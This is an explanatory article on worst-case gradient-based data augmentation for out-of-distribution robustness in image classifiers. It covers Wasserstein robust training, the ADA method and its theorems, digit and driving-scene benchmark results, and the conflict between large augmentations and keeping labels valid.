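# Worst-case gradient-based data augmentation for out-of-distribution robustness, and its conflict with semantic consistency

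## What problem is worst-case augmentation meant to solve?

An image classifier, usually a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers train the network on labeled pictures by adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. The trained network tends to work on new pictures from the same collection but often works much worse on pictures from elsewhere. Worst-case data augmentation is a proposed remedy that uses the network's errors to alter training pictures so that the network mislabels them, then trains the network on those pictures as well.

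Digit recognition is a small, widely used test case. MNIST contains handwritten digits, white on black and neatly centred. SVHN contains colour images of house numbers cropped from street photographs, often with a neighbouring digit in view. People who can read MNIST digits can also read these house numbers, but a network trained only on MNIST often misreads them. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST images in the ordinary way and tested it on SVHN. It got 27.83% right, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) had already run the same test in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* and got 28.3%, give or take 3.2 points over repeated runs.

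### Domains, and what ordinary training promises

In this literature, a *domain* is a probability distribution over labelled pictures. The *source domain* supplies the training data (here MNIST). A *target domain* is a different distribution, unseen in training, that supplies test data (here SVHN). *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on target domains.

Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It needs a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which is zero for a fully confident right answer and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Given $n$ training pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the network $f$ that minimises the average

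$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

A low average loss over a large training sample is decent evidence of a low loss at test time if the test pictures come from the same distribution. The average doesn't measure the loss on any other distribution. All MNIST backgrounds are black, so relying on a black background doesn't raise a network's training loss. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists texture and object backgrounds among the shortcuts that earlier researchers had found networks using, and mentions medical systems that fail at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data.

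*Single-domain generalization* is the task of training on one source domain to perform well on several unseen target domains. In the notation of *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), the training pairs come from a distribution $P_s$, and the classifier has to work under an unknown distribution $P_t \neq P_s$ that is inaccessible during training. Two related tasks are easier because the algorithm gets more information. In domain adaptation, it gets some images from the target domain, usually without labels. In ordinary domain generalization, it gets several source domains and can compare them to find regularities that hold in all of them, which it can't do with a single source.

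Having only one source domain also makes tuning harder. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing a method's settings by holding out each training domain in turn and testing on it, which requires at least two domains. Someone with a single source can check settings on held-out source images, but this favors settings that fit the source. Volpi and colleagues admit that the setting that controls how far their altered examples move cannot be properly cross-validated.

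Volpi and colleagues motivate this hard version of the problem with the example of a robot that has to label what its camera sees. Every task, environment and camera configuration creates a different target distribution, and these become known only after deployment. Qiao and colleagues add that privacy or the cost of collecting data may rule out a second source.

### What has to stay fixed

No classifier can do well on an arbitrary new distribution, since the new distribution might label every 3 as a 7. Some part of the problem has to stay the same, and this is usually assumed to be the labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$. Under this assumption, called *covariate shift*, only the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* with a dog, which is still a dog in a photo, a cartoon, a painting or a sketch.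 Volpi and colleagues give the example of adding colour to a greyscale image.

The assumption is a little imprecise when source and target have no images in common. MNIST contains no street photographs, so MNIST data alone cannot determine $P(y \mid x)$ when $x$ is a street photograph. In practice, the assumption means that a single rule, the one a human reader would apply, covers both datasets.

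Worst-case augmentation copies each original label onto the altered image, so it cannot handle a shift that changes the true mapping from image to label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include one test set with such a shift, Colored MNIST, and judge that their other six probably do not have one. Volpi and colleagues build the assumption that labels stay fixed into their mathematics by assigning an infinite penalty to any move that changes the label. The later methods in this family keep this assumption and the requirement that source and target share the same classes.

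### From augmentation to adversarial examples

*Data augmentation* means adding altered copies of training images with their original labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a typical recipe for photographs: random crops, horizontal flips, random colour changes, and conversion to greyscale with 10% probability. They expect augmentation to matter most when the alterations resemble the differences between domains. But whoever writes the recipe has to guess how the domains will differ and which alterations leave the class unchanged. The second guess depends on the task, because a flipped photo of a dog still shows a dog, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

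The *loss gradient* offers a way to choose alterations without a recipe. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training computes the slopes of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation with respect to the pixels shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Adjusting the pixels to raise the loss gives a picture on which this particular network does worse, and repeating the step gives a harder one. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered, by this or a similar search, so that a network misclassifies it.

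### Three aims that share the word "robustness"

Adversarial examples first drew attention as a security problem. An attacker changes an image by an amount too small for anyone to see, and the network's prediction changes. A defender can train on such images while keeping every pixel change tiny. The worst case is literal here, since a real attacker may be searching for it. A label is valid if a human would judge it still true of the altered image. Label validity takes almost no extra work to preserve in this setting, because a change too small to see leaves the class as it was.

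No adversary chooses corruptions such as blur, fog, sensor noise and heavy JPEG compression. They are visible but leave the object and composition intact, and an experimenter can vary their severity. In experiments by Qiao and colleagues, an ERM network trained on clean photographs scored 87.8% on average under the mildest corruptions and 56.1% under the most severe. The type of corruption mattered even more. At the highest severity, ERM scored 91.25% under changed brightness and 25.65% under impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

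A new domain, such as sketches for a network trained on photos, is a larger shift. A sketch of an elephant has no skin texture, no grey and usually no background, and nearly every pixel differs from any photograph of an elephant. This kind of shift has no adjustable severity level, and it is much less obvious which set of possible images the "worst case" should be chosen from.

Robustness to imperceptible attacks, robustness to corruptions and robustness to new domains are easily confused because research on them overlaps. Volpi and colleagues adapted the mathematics of earlier work on imperceptible attacks, changing how it measures distance so that images could change visibly while keeping their content. Researchers also routinely test one method on both corruptions and new domains in the same paper. But a gain on noisy images does not show that a model recognizes sketches better, and that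 claim requires a test on sketches.

### The idea and the difficulty

Worst-case augmentation creates training examples on which the current model does badly. Suppose the MNIST network fails on house numbers because it relies on accidents of MNIST, such as the black background. Changing those accidents should then raise its loss. The method uses the gradient to alter a batch of digits in the direction that increases the loss, keeps their old labels, and treats the batch as a sample from a domain nobody has collected. It trains the network on the altered digits together with the originals, then repeats the process with the updated network. Qiao and colleagues call the resulting domains "fictitious" yet "challenging". The formal goal is a low loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the source. Nobody has to know in advance that the target will be street photographs, but the method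 relies on the network being weak in the same directions in which real domains differ. The gradient reflects only the network's weaknesses, so it can't guarantee this overlap.

The main difficulty is keeping the labels true. The search can raise the loss on a 3 by changing the background, but it can also do so by closing the digit's open left side so that it becomes an 8, and nothing built into the search favours the first change. A network that then answers "8" is right, yet training under the label 3 penalises it. Methods therefore add a *semantic consistency constraint*, a penalty or limit meant to keep each altered example in its original class, typically by keeping it near where it started. But a house number is far from a handwritten digit, and a limit tight enough to prevent the 8 may also prevent anything resembling a street photograph. Qiao and colleagues give this conflict as a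 reason why fictitious domains end up too close to the source. In *PAPT++*, a method that makes its hard examples with an image generator, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a set of allowed distributions that is too narrow misses useful shifts, while one that is too flexible lets in unrealistic or mislabelled pictures. They also warn that an unconstrained search may produce pictures full of artefacts, which have a high loss but show nothing meaningful.

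### The test sets

Seven test sets recur in this research. The per-domain counts for PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet come from *Soft Prompt Generation for Domain Generalization* (2024).

| Test set | Task | Domains | Size | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 digits | MNIST (source), SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN, USPS | 10,000 MNIST images for training | Background, colour, form of the digit |
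| CIFAR-10-C | 10 object classes | 19 corruptions, each at 5 severities | 50,000 clean training images; 10,000 test images per corruption and severity | Image quality |
| PACS | 7 object classes | Photo (1,670), Art Painting (2,048), Cartoon (2,344), Sketch (3,929) | 9,991 | Style |
| VLCS | 5 object classes | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 10,729 | Which photo collection |
| OfficeHome | 65 object classes | Art (2,427), Clipart (4,365), Product (4,439), Real World (4,357) | 15,588 | Style |
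| DomainNet | 345 object classes | Clipart (48,129), Infograph (51,605), Painting (72,266), Quickdraw (172,500), Real (172,947), Sketch (69,128) | 586,575 | Style |
| SYNTHIA | Label every pixel of a driving scene | 3 places, each in 5 conditions | 900 images sampled per source domain | Place, weather, season, light |

In Digits, MNIST-M shows MNIST digits over patches of colour photographs, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits from American mail. USPS looks so much like MNIST that the ERM network of Qiao and colleagues scored 76.94% on it. An average over the four targets therefore combines one easy target with three hard ones.

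CIFAR-10-C has four families of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Besides accuracy, Qiao and colleagues report a *mean corruption error*, which is the ratio of a method's error to ERM's, averaged across the corruptions. A value below 1 means the method improves on ERM.

Li and colleagues assembled PACS because earlier benchmarks, such as VLCS, contained only photographs. They compared the average network features of the domains in each set and found a clearly larger gap in PACS. The PACS classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) lists the VLCS classes as bird, car, chair, dog and person. Some papers give VLCS only 7,510 images, which is 70% of 10,729. Because 70% is a common training share for this set, the smaller figure probably leaves out the test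 images.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), "product" images in OfficeHome show objects without a background, and "real world" images show objects photographed with a regular camera. SYNTHIA's computer-generated images show a highway, a New York-like city and an old European town at dawn, in fog, at night, in spring and in winter. Scores on SYNTHIA are *mean intersection over union*, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area covered by at least one of them, calculated for each class and averaged over classes.

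Papers commonly test on the object sets in one of two ways, and the choice affects how to read their scores. Many train on all domains but one and test on the one left out, while single-domain papers train on one domain and test on all the others. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 85.7% for ERM on PACS under the first protocol, and Xu and colleagues list 66.9% under the second. The two set-ups may differ in other details as well, but scores from the two protocols do not belong in one ranking.

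The networks are also usually pretrained on a large outside dataset. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that without this pretraining, a ResNet-50 reaches only 36.3% on PACS, 17.2% on OfficeHome and 7.6% on DomainNet. "Unseen" on these datasets therefore means absent from the labelled source data, and a pretrained network may well have been trained on similar images already.

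## How does a gradient turn training examples into a new distribution?

Volpi and colleagues called their version of worst-case augmentation Adversarial Data Augmentation (ADA). The procedure is short, but its justification starts from a worst case over whole distributions. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), a paper about attacks too small to see, had already connected such a worst case to changes in individual images.

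### The worst case over nearby distributions

Let $P_0$ be the source distribution, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ the loss on a picture $x$ with label $y$. Sinha and colleagues replace ERM's average loss with

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

The inner part finds the distribution $P$ within distance $\rho$ of the source that has the highest average loss ("sup", short for supremum, is in effect a maximum). The outer part chooses weights that make this highest loss as low as possible. The allowed distributions form the *uncertainty set*, here a ball of radius $\rho$ around the source.

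The distance $W_c$ is the *Wasserstein distance*. Think of a distribution as a heap of probability spread over pictures, and let $c(x,x_0)$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from $x_0$ to $x$. Then

$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}[c(x,x_0)],$$

where $M$ ranges over all plans for turning one heap into the other and "inf" picks the cheapest. The limit $\rho$ applies to the average cost. With a budget of 0.1, the search can move every picture at a cost of 0.1, or move a tenth of them at a cost of 1 and leave the rest alone.

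As Sinha and colleagues point out, a Wasserstein ball around $P_0$ includes distributions with a different *support*, meaning a different set of possible pictures. Such a distribution can include a red digit on a green background if that picture is close enough to the original digit. Other common measures, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same pictures. That divergence is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to a picture that $P_0$ never produces, so a Kullback-Leibler ball around the MNIST training set contains only reweighted versions of it, for example with sloppy 4s counted more often.

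### From distributions to single pictures

Nobody can search through all these distributions directly. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the hard limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ on distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]-\gamma\,W_c(P,P_0)\big\}.$$

A high $\gamma$ makes movement expensive and corresponds to a small ball.

The penalised problem splits into one small problem per picture. Choosing a distribution $P$ and the cheapest plan for reaching it amounts to deciding where each source picture's probability should go. With no shared limit left, the destination of one picture has no effect on the options for another. The best choice for a source picture $x_0$ is to send all its probability to the point where loss minus moving cost is highest. So the inner problem equals the source average of

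$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)=\sup_{x}\big\{\ell(\theta;x,y_0)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}.$$

This is the *dual* result, and $\phi_\gamma$ is the *robust surrogate loss*. The dual replaces the search over distributions with a search for the worst altered picture for each training example, which we can attempt with gradient ascent on pixels. Together, these altered pictures form the worst distribution for that $\gamma$.

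The infinite penalty on changing the label keeps it at $y_0$, but does not stop the picture from changing so much that $y_0$ is no longer the correct label.

### What the pixel version certifies

Sinha and colleagues use the squared pixel distance $\lVert x-x_0\rVert_2^2$ as the cost. If the loss is smooth in the pixels and $\gamma$ is large enough, the expression inside $\phi_\gamma$ has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. A smooth loss is one whose slope changes at a bounded rate as the picture changes. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input, have sharp corners, so they are not smooth. Finding the worst altered picture for these networks is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

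Their main guarantee says that, for a bounded loss and with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for every radius $\rho$, every $\gamma$ and every setting of the weights. The error term $\epsilon_n(t)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the training set grows. The right-hand side is a certificate, an upper limit on the average loss under any distribution in the ball, including ones nobody has sampled. It is tightest at the radius equal to the average cost of the moves that the search actually makes.

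The certificate covers average loss, so the loss on individual images can be much higher. It also assumes that the labels in the shifted distribution are right. The paper acknowledges that the bound may be too loose for security-critical use, because its error term depends on the size of the network. The plots comparing the certificate with measured losses omit that term. The most important limitation for new domains is that the guarantee is informative only for small balls around the training distribution. At small $\gamma$, which corresponds to larger balls, the search is not guaranteed to find the worst case, and the paper calls the method a heuristic there. In the paper's tests, the method matched or beat rival defences against imperceptible attacks but did worse than them against large ones.

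Their MNIST experiment shows an early sign of the labelling problem. Every method they compared scored at least 99% on ordinary test digits. They then reduced the penalty for changing the image until each network misread an altered 8. The network trained with their method read it as a 3, and they judged its mistakes on such pictures reasonable to the human eye. They explain that its gradients point towards pictures of other classes. This is useful for a defence, since only a meaningful change now fools the network, but in data augmentation the altered picture would be a 3 labelled 8.

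### Measuring distance in features

A new domain lies far away in pixels. Recolouring the background of an MNIST digit changes most of the picture's numbers and leaves the digit as readable as before, so a pixel cost charges heavily for the very change that ADA is meant to allow. Volpi and colleagues therefore measure distance in the network's last hidden layer. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers, or *features*, that this layer computes for a picture $x$. Their cost is

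$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-g(x_0)\rVert_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y_0\},$$

where the last term is the infinite penalty on changing the label. They call the space of features the *semantic space*, citing evidence that distances in the features of large networks tend to match differences in visual meaning. Two pictures can then differ in nearly every pixel and still count as close. But the loss also depends on the picture only through $g(x)$, so any rise in loss requires some movement in features.

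The features come from the network being trained, so they change as it learns. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2018, where Volpi and colleagues published the work, doubted that feature distance would be very informative early in training. This is a fair worry in the digit experiment, where the first search begins after the network has trained on 3,200 pictures (100 steps with batches of 32), less than a third of one pass through the training set.

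A distance that depends on the network's weights also makes the training gradient approximate. When the cost is fixed, as in the work of Sinha and colleagues, the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered picture, so training on the surrogate means training on altered pictures. Volpi and colleagues use the same rule "under suitable conditions", but their cost $c_\theta$ depends on the weights below the final layer. Differentiating the surrogate with respect to those weights gives an extra term for the change in cost. The rule leaves this term out, so it is exact only for the final layer.

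### The algorithm

ADA starts from a labelled training set of $n$ pictures and repeats the following round $K$ times.

1. Train the network for a set number of steps on the current training set.
2. Draw $n$ pictures at random from that set and copy them.
3. Move each copy uphill for a set number of steps, using $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\{\ell(\theta;x,y)-\gamma\,c_\theta(x,x_{\text{start}})\}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $x_{\text{start}}$ is the picture before this round's changes.
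4. Add the altered copies to the training set under their old labels.

The copies added in one round are called an *augmented domain*. After the last round, the network trains on the original examples and all the augmented domains. With 10,000 original digits, four rounds produce a training set of 50,000 images, 40,000 of them from the search. On digits, Volpi and colleagues used 15 ascent steps with $\eta=1$ and 100 training steps per round. On driving scenes, they used 50 ascent steps with $\eta=2$ and 500 training steps per round.

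At the first ascent step, the copy is identical to the original image, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the copy moves only in the direction that raises the loss. Once the copy's features have shifted, the penalty starts to pull it back toward the original. The network's weights stay fixed during the search, and old copies stay in the training set after the network has learned to classify them. The procedure, which Volpi and colleagues describe as a heuristic, therefore only approximates steady training on $\phi_\gamma$.

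Volpi and colleagues' formula and algorithm listing differ on where a round begins. In the formula, every picture continues from where the previous round left it, whereas the listing draws starting points from the whole collection, so about half of those in round two are unaltered originals. Both versions measure distance from the start of the current round, so a picture altered in several rounds can end up far from the original while the penalty covers only its latest change.

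### Where an altered picture lands

Volpi and colleagues prove two theorems about a single round. The first locates the altered picture in feature space. Write $z_0=g(x_0)$ for the original features, $\nabla\ell$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the features, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which records how that slope changes. Replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation near $z_0$ and subtracting the penalty gives

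$$\ell(z_0)+\nabla\ell^{\top}(z-z_0)+\tfrac12(z-z_0)^{\top}H(z-z_0)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero yields

$$z\approx z_0+(\gamma I-H)^{-1}\nabla\ell,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A *Newton step* is a jump to the peak or trough of a quadratic approximation. Adding a multiple of the identity to keep the jump short is *Tikhonov regularisation*, so the altered picture lands roughly one regularised Newton step uphill from the original. The theorem bounds the error of this estimate by an amount that shrinks like $1/\gamma^2$ if the search finds the exact maximum. The matrix $H$ also changes the step by an amount of order $1/\gamma^2$. For large $\gamma$ the theorem thus promises little more than a plain gradient step of $\nabla\ell/\gamma$.

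For example, suppose a network has two features and two classes, with class weights $(1,0)$ for the true class and $(-1,0)$ for the other, and a picture has features $(1,0)$. The picture's score for each class is the dot product of its features and that class's weights, which gives 1 for the true class and −1 for the other. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the true class gets 0.88. The predicted class changes where the first feature equals 0, so the decision boundary is 1 unit from the picture.

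Along the first feature, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-2z})$. At $z=1$ its slope is −0.238 and its second derivative is 0.420. The Newton step therefore has length $0.238/(\gamma-0.420)$, which is 0.15 for $\gamma=2$ and 0.025 for $\gamma=10$. Solving for the exact maximum gives 0.156 and 0.025, so the approximation is good for both values of $\gamma$. The altered example stays far on the correct side of the boundary in both cases, and at $\gamma=10$ it moves a fortieth of the distance to the boundary.

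The theorem is accurate only when $\gamma$ is large enough that examples hardly move. At $\gamma=1$, the formula predicts a step of 0.41, but the exact maximum lies on the decision boundary, 1 unit away. At $\gamma=0.5$, the maximum is almost 4 units away, about 3 units past the boundary.

### Worst-case training as a regulariser

The second theorem describes the effect on training. To a first approximation, moving the features by $d$ raises the loss by $\nabla\ell^{\top}d$ and costs $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert d\rVert_2^2$. The best move is $d=\nabla\ell/\gamma$. It gains $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2^2/\gamma$ and costs half that, which leaves

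$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2^2.$$

Training on altered examples thus resembles ordinary training with an added penalty, or *regulariser*, on the slope of the loss. For a softmax classifier the slope has a simple form. If $w_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives that class, then

$$\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2^2=\Big\lVert w_y-\sum_j p_j w_j\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

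The sum is an average of the class weights, weighted by the network's predictions. The penalty pulls this average towards the weights of the true class. Ridge regularisation, a standard alternative, pulls all weights towards zero regardless of the example, whereas ADA's penalty depends on the data. ADA's penalty vanishes when the network assigns all the probability to the true class and grows when the probability is spread across classes. In the two-class case above, the squared slope is 0.057 when the true class has a probability of 0.88, and it would be 1 if both classes had equal probability.

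Volpi and colleagues print the coefficient as $1/\gamma$, but their proof supports $1/(2\gamma)$. The proof derives the bounds $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2^2/(2(\gamma\pm L))$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, but the theorem states them without the 2. A different convention doesn't explain the discrepancy, because omitting the one-half from the cost, as Sinha and colleagues do, would give $1/(4\gamma)$. The printed upper bound is still true but looser than necessary, and the printed lower bound can fail. In the two-class case at $\gamma=10$, the surrogate exceeds the loss by 0.0030, which is less than the printed lower bound of 0.0041. The coefficient $1/(2\gamma)$ predicts 0.0028, and $1/\gamma$ predicts 0.0057. The error amounts to rescaling $\gamma$ and doesn't change the interpretation.

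### Do the assumptions hold?

Both theorems assume that the features cover the whole space, so that some picture exists for every list of feature values. This is false for a layer of ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative. Volpi and colleagues do not name the activation function of their digit network, but the assumption would fail for any continuous network, because pixel values are bounded and so the features are too. It would often be enough for some picture to produce the particular features that the formula picks. In the two-class case this is plausible for the short steps at $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=10$, but at $\gamma=0.5$ the target has a first feature of about −3, which no ReLU layer can output. Even where a suitable picture exists, the theorem does not require it to look like a digit.

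Gradient ascent also has to find that picture by changing pixels. Volpi and colleagues write that this search is efficient for smooth losses if the feature cost is strongly convex in the pixels, meaning that it rises at least quadratically in every direction. They say any linear network satisfies this condition, but that is true only if every change in pixels changes some feature. The network therefore needs at least as many features as pixel values, which means at least 3,072 features for their resized digits.

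The assumption of a large $\gamma$ matters more for the experiments. The second theorem requires $\gamma$ to exceed $L(\theta)$, which is twice the length of the longest class weight vector times the summed lengths of all of them. Ten classes with weight vectors of length 1 give $L(\theta)=20$. Smaller weights lower the threshold, and the paper doesn't report the final weights, so $\gamma=1$ might satisfy the condition in some runs. But all the driving scenes and several digit comparisons use $\gamma=1$, and the ensemble described below goes down to $\gamma=10^{-6}$, which would require weights close to zero. Most of the experiments therefore allowed larger changes to the training examples than the theorems cover.

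### Results on digits

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tried eleven values of $\gamma$, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, with one to four rounds for each value. The following percentages are their accuracies averaged over the eleven values.

| Target domain | ERM | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
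| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

More rounds help modestly on the three distant targets. The best single result on SVHN is 34.6%, with $\gamma=0.01$ and four rounds, but choosing that setting would require seeing the test scores first. Repeated runs of one setting typically vary by two or three points on SVHN, so small differences between settings mean little.

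$\gamma$ has little visible effect on accuracy. Averaged over the number of rounds, SVHN accuracy stays between 30.2% and 32.9% as $\gamma$ varies across ten orders of magnitude, with no clear trend. Volpi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since ADA with two rounds beats ERM on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN for every $\gamma$, and nobody can tune $\gamma$ without target data. It is also puzzling, because in the theory $\gamma$ controls how far an example moves. At $\gamma=10^4$, the exact maximum in the two-class case lies about 0.00002 units from the start, yet ADA with that setting and four rounds reached 34.0% on SVHN. One likely reason is that the search rarely reaches its maximum. When $\gamma$ is tiny, 15 steps of fixed size limit the movement more than the penalty does. When $\gamma$ is huge, a step size of 1 can overshoot, because the penalty may move the example further in a single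 step than the distance it is supposed to correct.

Volpi and colleagues compared feature distance with pixel distance, using one round and $\gamma=10^4$ for both, and found that feature distance gave better accuracy on unseen domains. But $\gamma$ multiplies a different quantity in each version, so the same value can be a much stronger penalty in one than in the other. A fair test would tune $\gamma$ separately for each version or match the average distance moved. A second NIPS reviewer, who leaned towards rejection, asked what feature distance adds over pixel distance and suggested trying several layers. The reviewer also wanted an analysis of the added pictures, which would have been a chance to check their labels.

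On USPS, ADA does worse than ERM in all 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and rounds. The average accuracy drop is small, between one and two points, but it matters to anyone who doesn't know how far the target will be from the source. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to USPS being similar to MNIST, the source, because a search for hard cases doesn't explore the region near the source. They suspect a trade-off between performance on distant and nearby domains. A third reviewer pointed out that they didn't report accuracy on MNIST itself, which would have shown whether the network also got worse at its original task.

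With $\gamma=1$, ADA beat dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random parts of the network during training, on the three distant targets. Adding one round of ADA to ridge regularisation improved on ridge alone, and the two effects roughly added up. ADDA, a domain adaptation method that uses unlabelled target pictures, was clearly better than ADA on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. ADA was better on SYN, and ADDA failed to converge on SVHN.

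Because $\gamma$ is difficult to choose, Volpi and colleagues also trained an ensemble of seven networks with $\gamma=1, 0.1, \dots, 10^{-6}$. For each test image, they used the prediction of the network with the highest softmax confidence, although their formula compares the raw class scores before softmax. To control for the effect of ensembling, they built an ERM ensemble of the same size from different random starting weights. In several tests, though again not on USPS, the ADA ensemble did better than both this control and single ADA networks, with larger gains for more rounds. They did not test seven ADA networks that share one value of $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ matters little for single networks, the gain may come from combining any seven ADA networks rather than from using different values of $\gamma$.

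### Results on driving scenes

For SYNTHIA, Volpi and colleagues trained on one place in one condition and tested on the two other places in all five conditions. They used one round and $\gamma=1$, which they call an arbitrary choice. The appendix to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2018) lists 100 such comparisons. ADA has the higher mean intersection over union in 84 of them, including all 50 with training scenes from the highway and 34 of the 50 with training scenes from the New York-like city.

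Volpi and colleagues highlight the networks trained on night scenes, where they say ADA always beats ERM by a statistically significant margin. They explain that ERM becomes strongly biased towards dark scenery and that training on worst cases overcomes this bias. Averages over the five test conditions support the gain, but the spring results make the explanation less convincing.

| Training scenes | Test place | ERM | ADA |
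|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, night | New York-like city | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Highway, night | Old European town | 14.5 | 23.0 |
| New York-like city, night | Highway | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| New York-like city, night | Old European town | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| Highway, spring | New York-like city | 14.5 | 21.1 |
| Highway, spring | Old European town | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| New York-like city, spring | Highway | 15.8 | 13.5 |
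| New York-like city, spring | Old European town | 24.6 | 22.2 |

A network trained on the highway in spring gains nearly as much as one trained there at night, although its training scenes are bright. One trained on the city in spring loses more than two points in both places. Even the network trained on the city at night does worse than ERM on the old town at dawn and in fog. The training place seems to matter at least as much as darkness. Volpi and colleagues do not explain the losses in spring.

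## Why does keeping labels valid limit how far an example can move?

Qiao and colleagues write that ADA's penalty "severely constrains the semantic distance" between a picture and its altered copy. The penalty restricts movement in whatever features the network currently computes, but it includes no check that the label is still valid, which is the benefit that might justify so tight a constraint.

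### The infinite cost compares a label with its own copy

ADA's cost function adds an infinite penalty if the altered picture's label differs from the original's. The algorithm copies the original label, so the penalty never applies, even if the search turns a 3 into an 8. Qiao and colleagues use the same term in their method, M-ADA. Deleting it from either method's update rule would not change any of the altered pictures.

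A real check would compare the old label with what the altered picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalises this with a *labelling oracle*, a function that gives every picture the class a human would give it, or a "garbage" class if a human would see no class in it. To consult the oracle in the digit experiment of Volpi and colleagues, a person would have to inspect 10,000 pictures after each of 15 ascent steps, which makes 150,000 inspections per round. The network's own prediction can't replace the person, because penalising changed predictions would rule out the misclassified pictures that the search is meant to find.

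So keeping labels valid depends entirely on the feature distance, which does this well only if it tracks meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every picture lies closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because given such a distance and one labelled example per class, we could classify any new picture correctly by assigning it the class of its nearest example.

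The lemma concerns perfect alignment, though, and ADA could work under a weaker condition. Along the paths the search actually takes, the feature distance would only need to grow large before the class changes. The lemma doesn't rule this out, and Volpi and colleagues do not report whether their altered digits satisfy it.

### Which pixel changes the gradient produces

ADA's feature penalty allows large pixel changes that don't change the features. But the objective doesn't reward these changes, because the loss also depends on the image only through its features.

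The chain rule makes this precise. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to the pixels. The search follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x\{\ell-\gamma c_\theta\}=J^{\top}\big(\nabla_z\ell-\gamma(z-z_0)\big),$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of the current picture and $z_0$ that of the starting picture. Take a pixel change $v$ that leaves the features alone, so that $Jv=0$. Its dot product with the gradient is zero, whatever the values of $\ell$ and $\gamma$. Gradient ascent never moves in that direction, even though the penalty would charge nothing for it.

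Among changes that affect the features, gradient ascent mainly makes those with the largest effect per unit of pixel change. Suppose a single feature equals $10u+0.1v$, where $u$ is the strength of a faint texture and $v$ is the background brightness. A gradient step that raises the feature by 1 changes the texture by about 0.1 and the background by about 0.001. Raising it by 1 through the background alone would require a brightness change of 10. Both changes have the same effect on the loss and on the penalty, but the gradient step barely changes how the picture looks. Imperceptible attacks work this way, which makes the method poorly suited to getting from white-on-black digits to street photographs.

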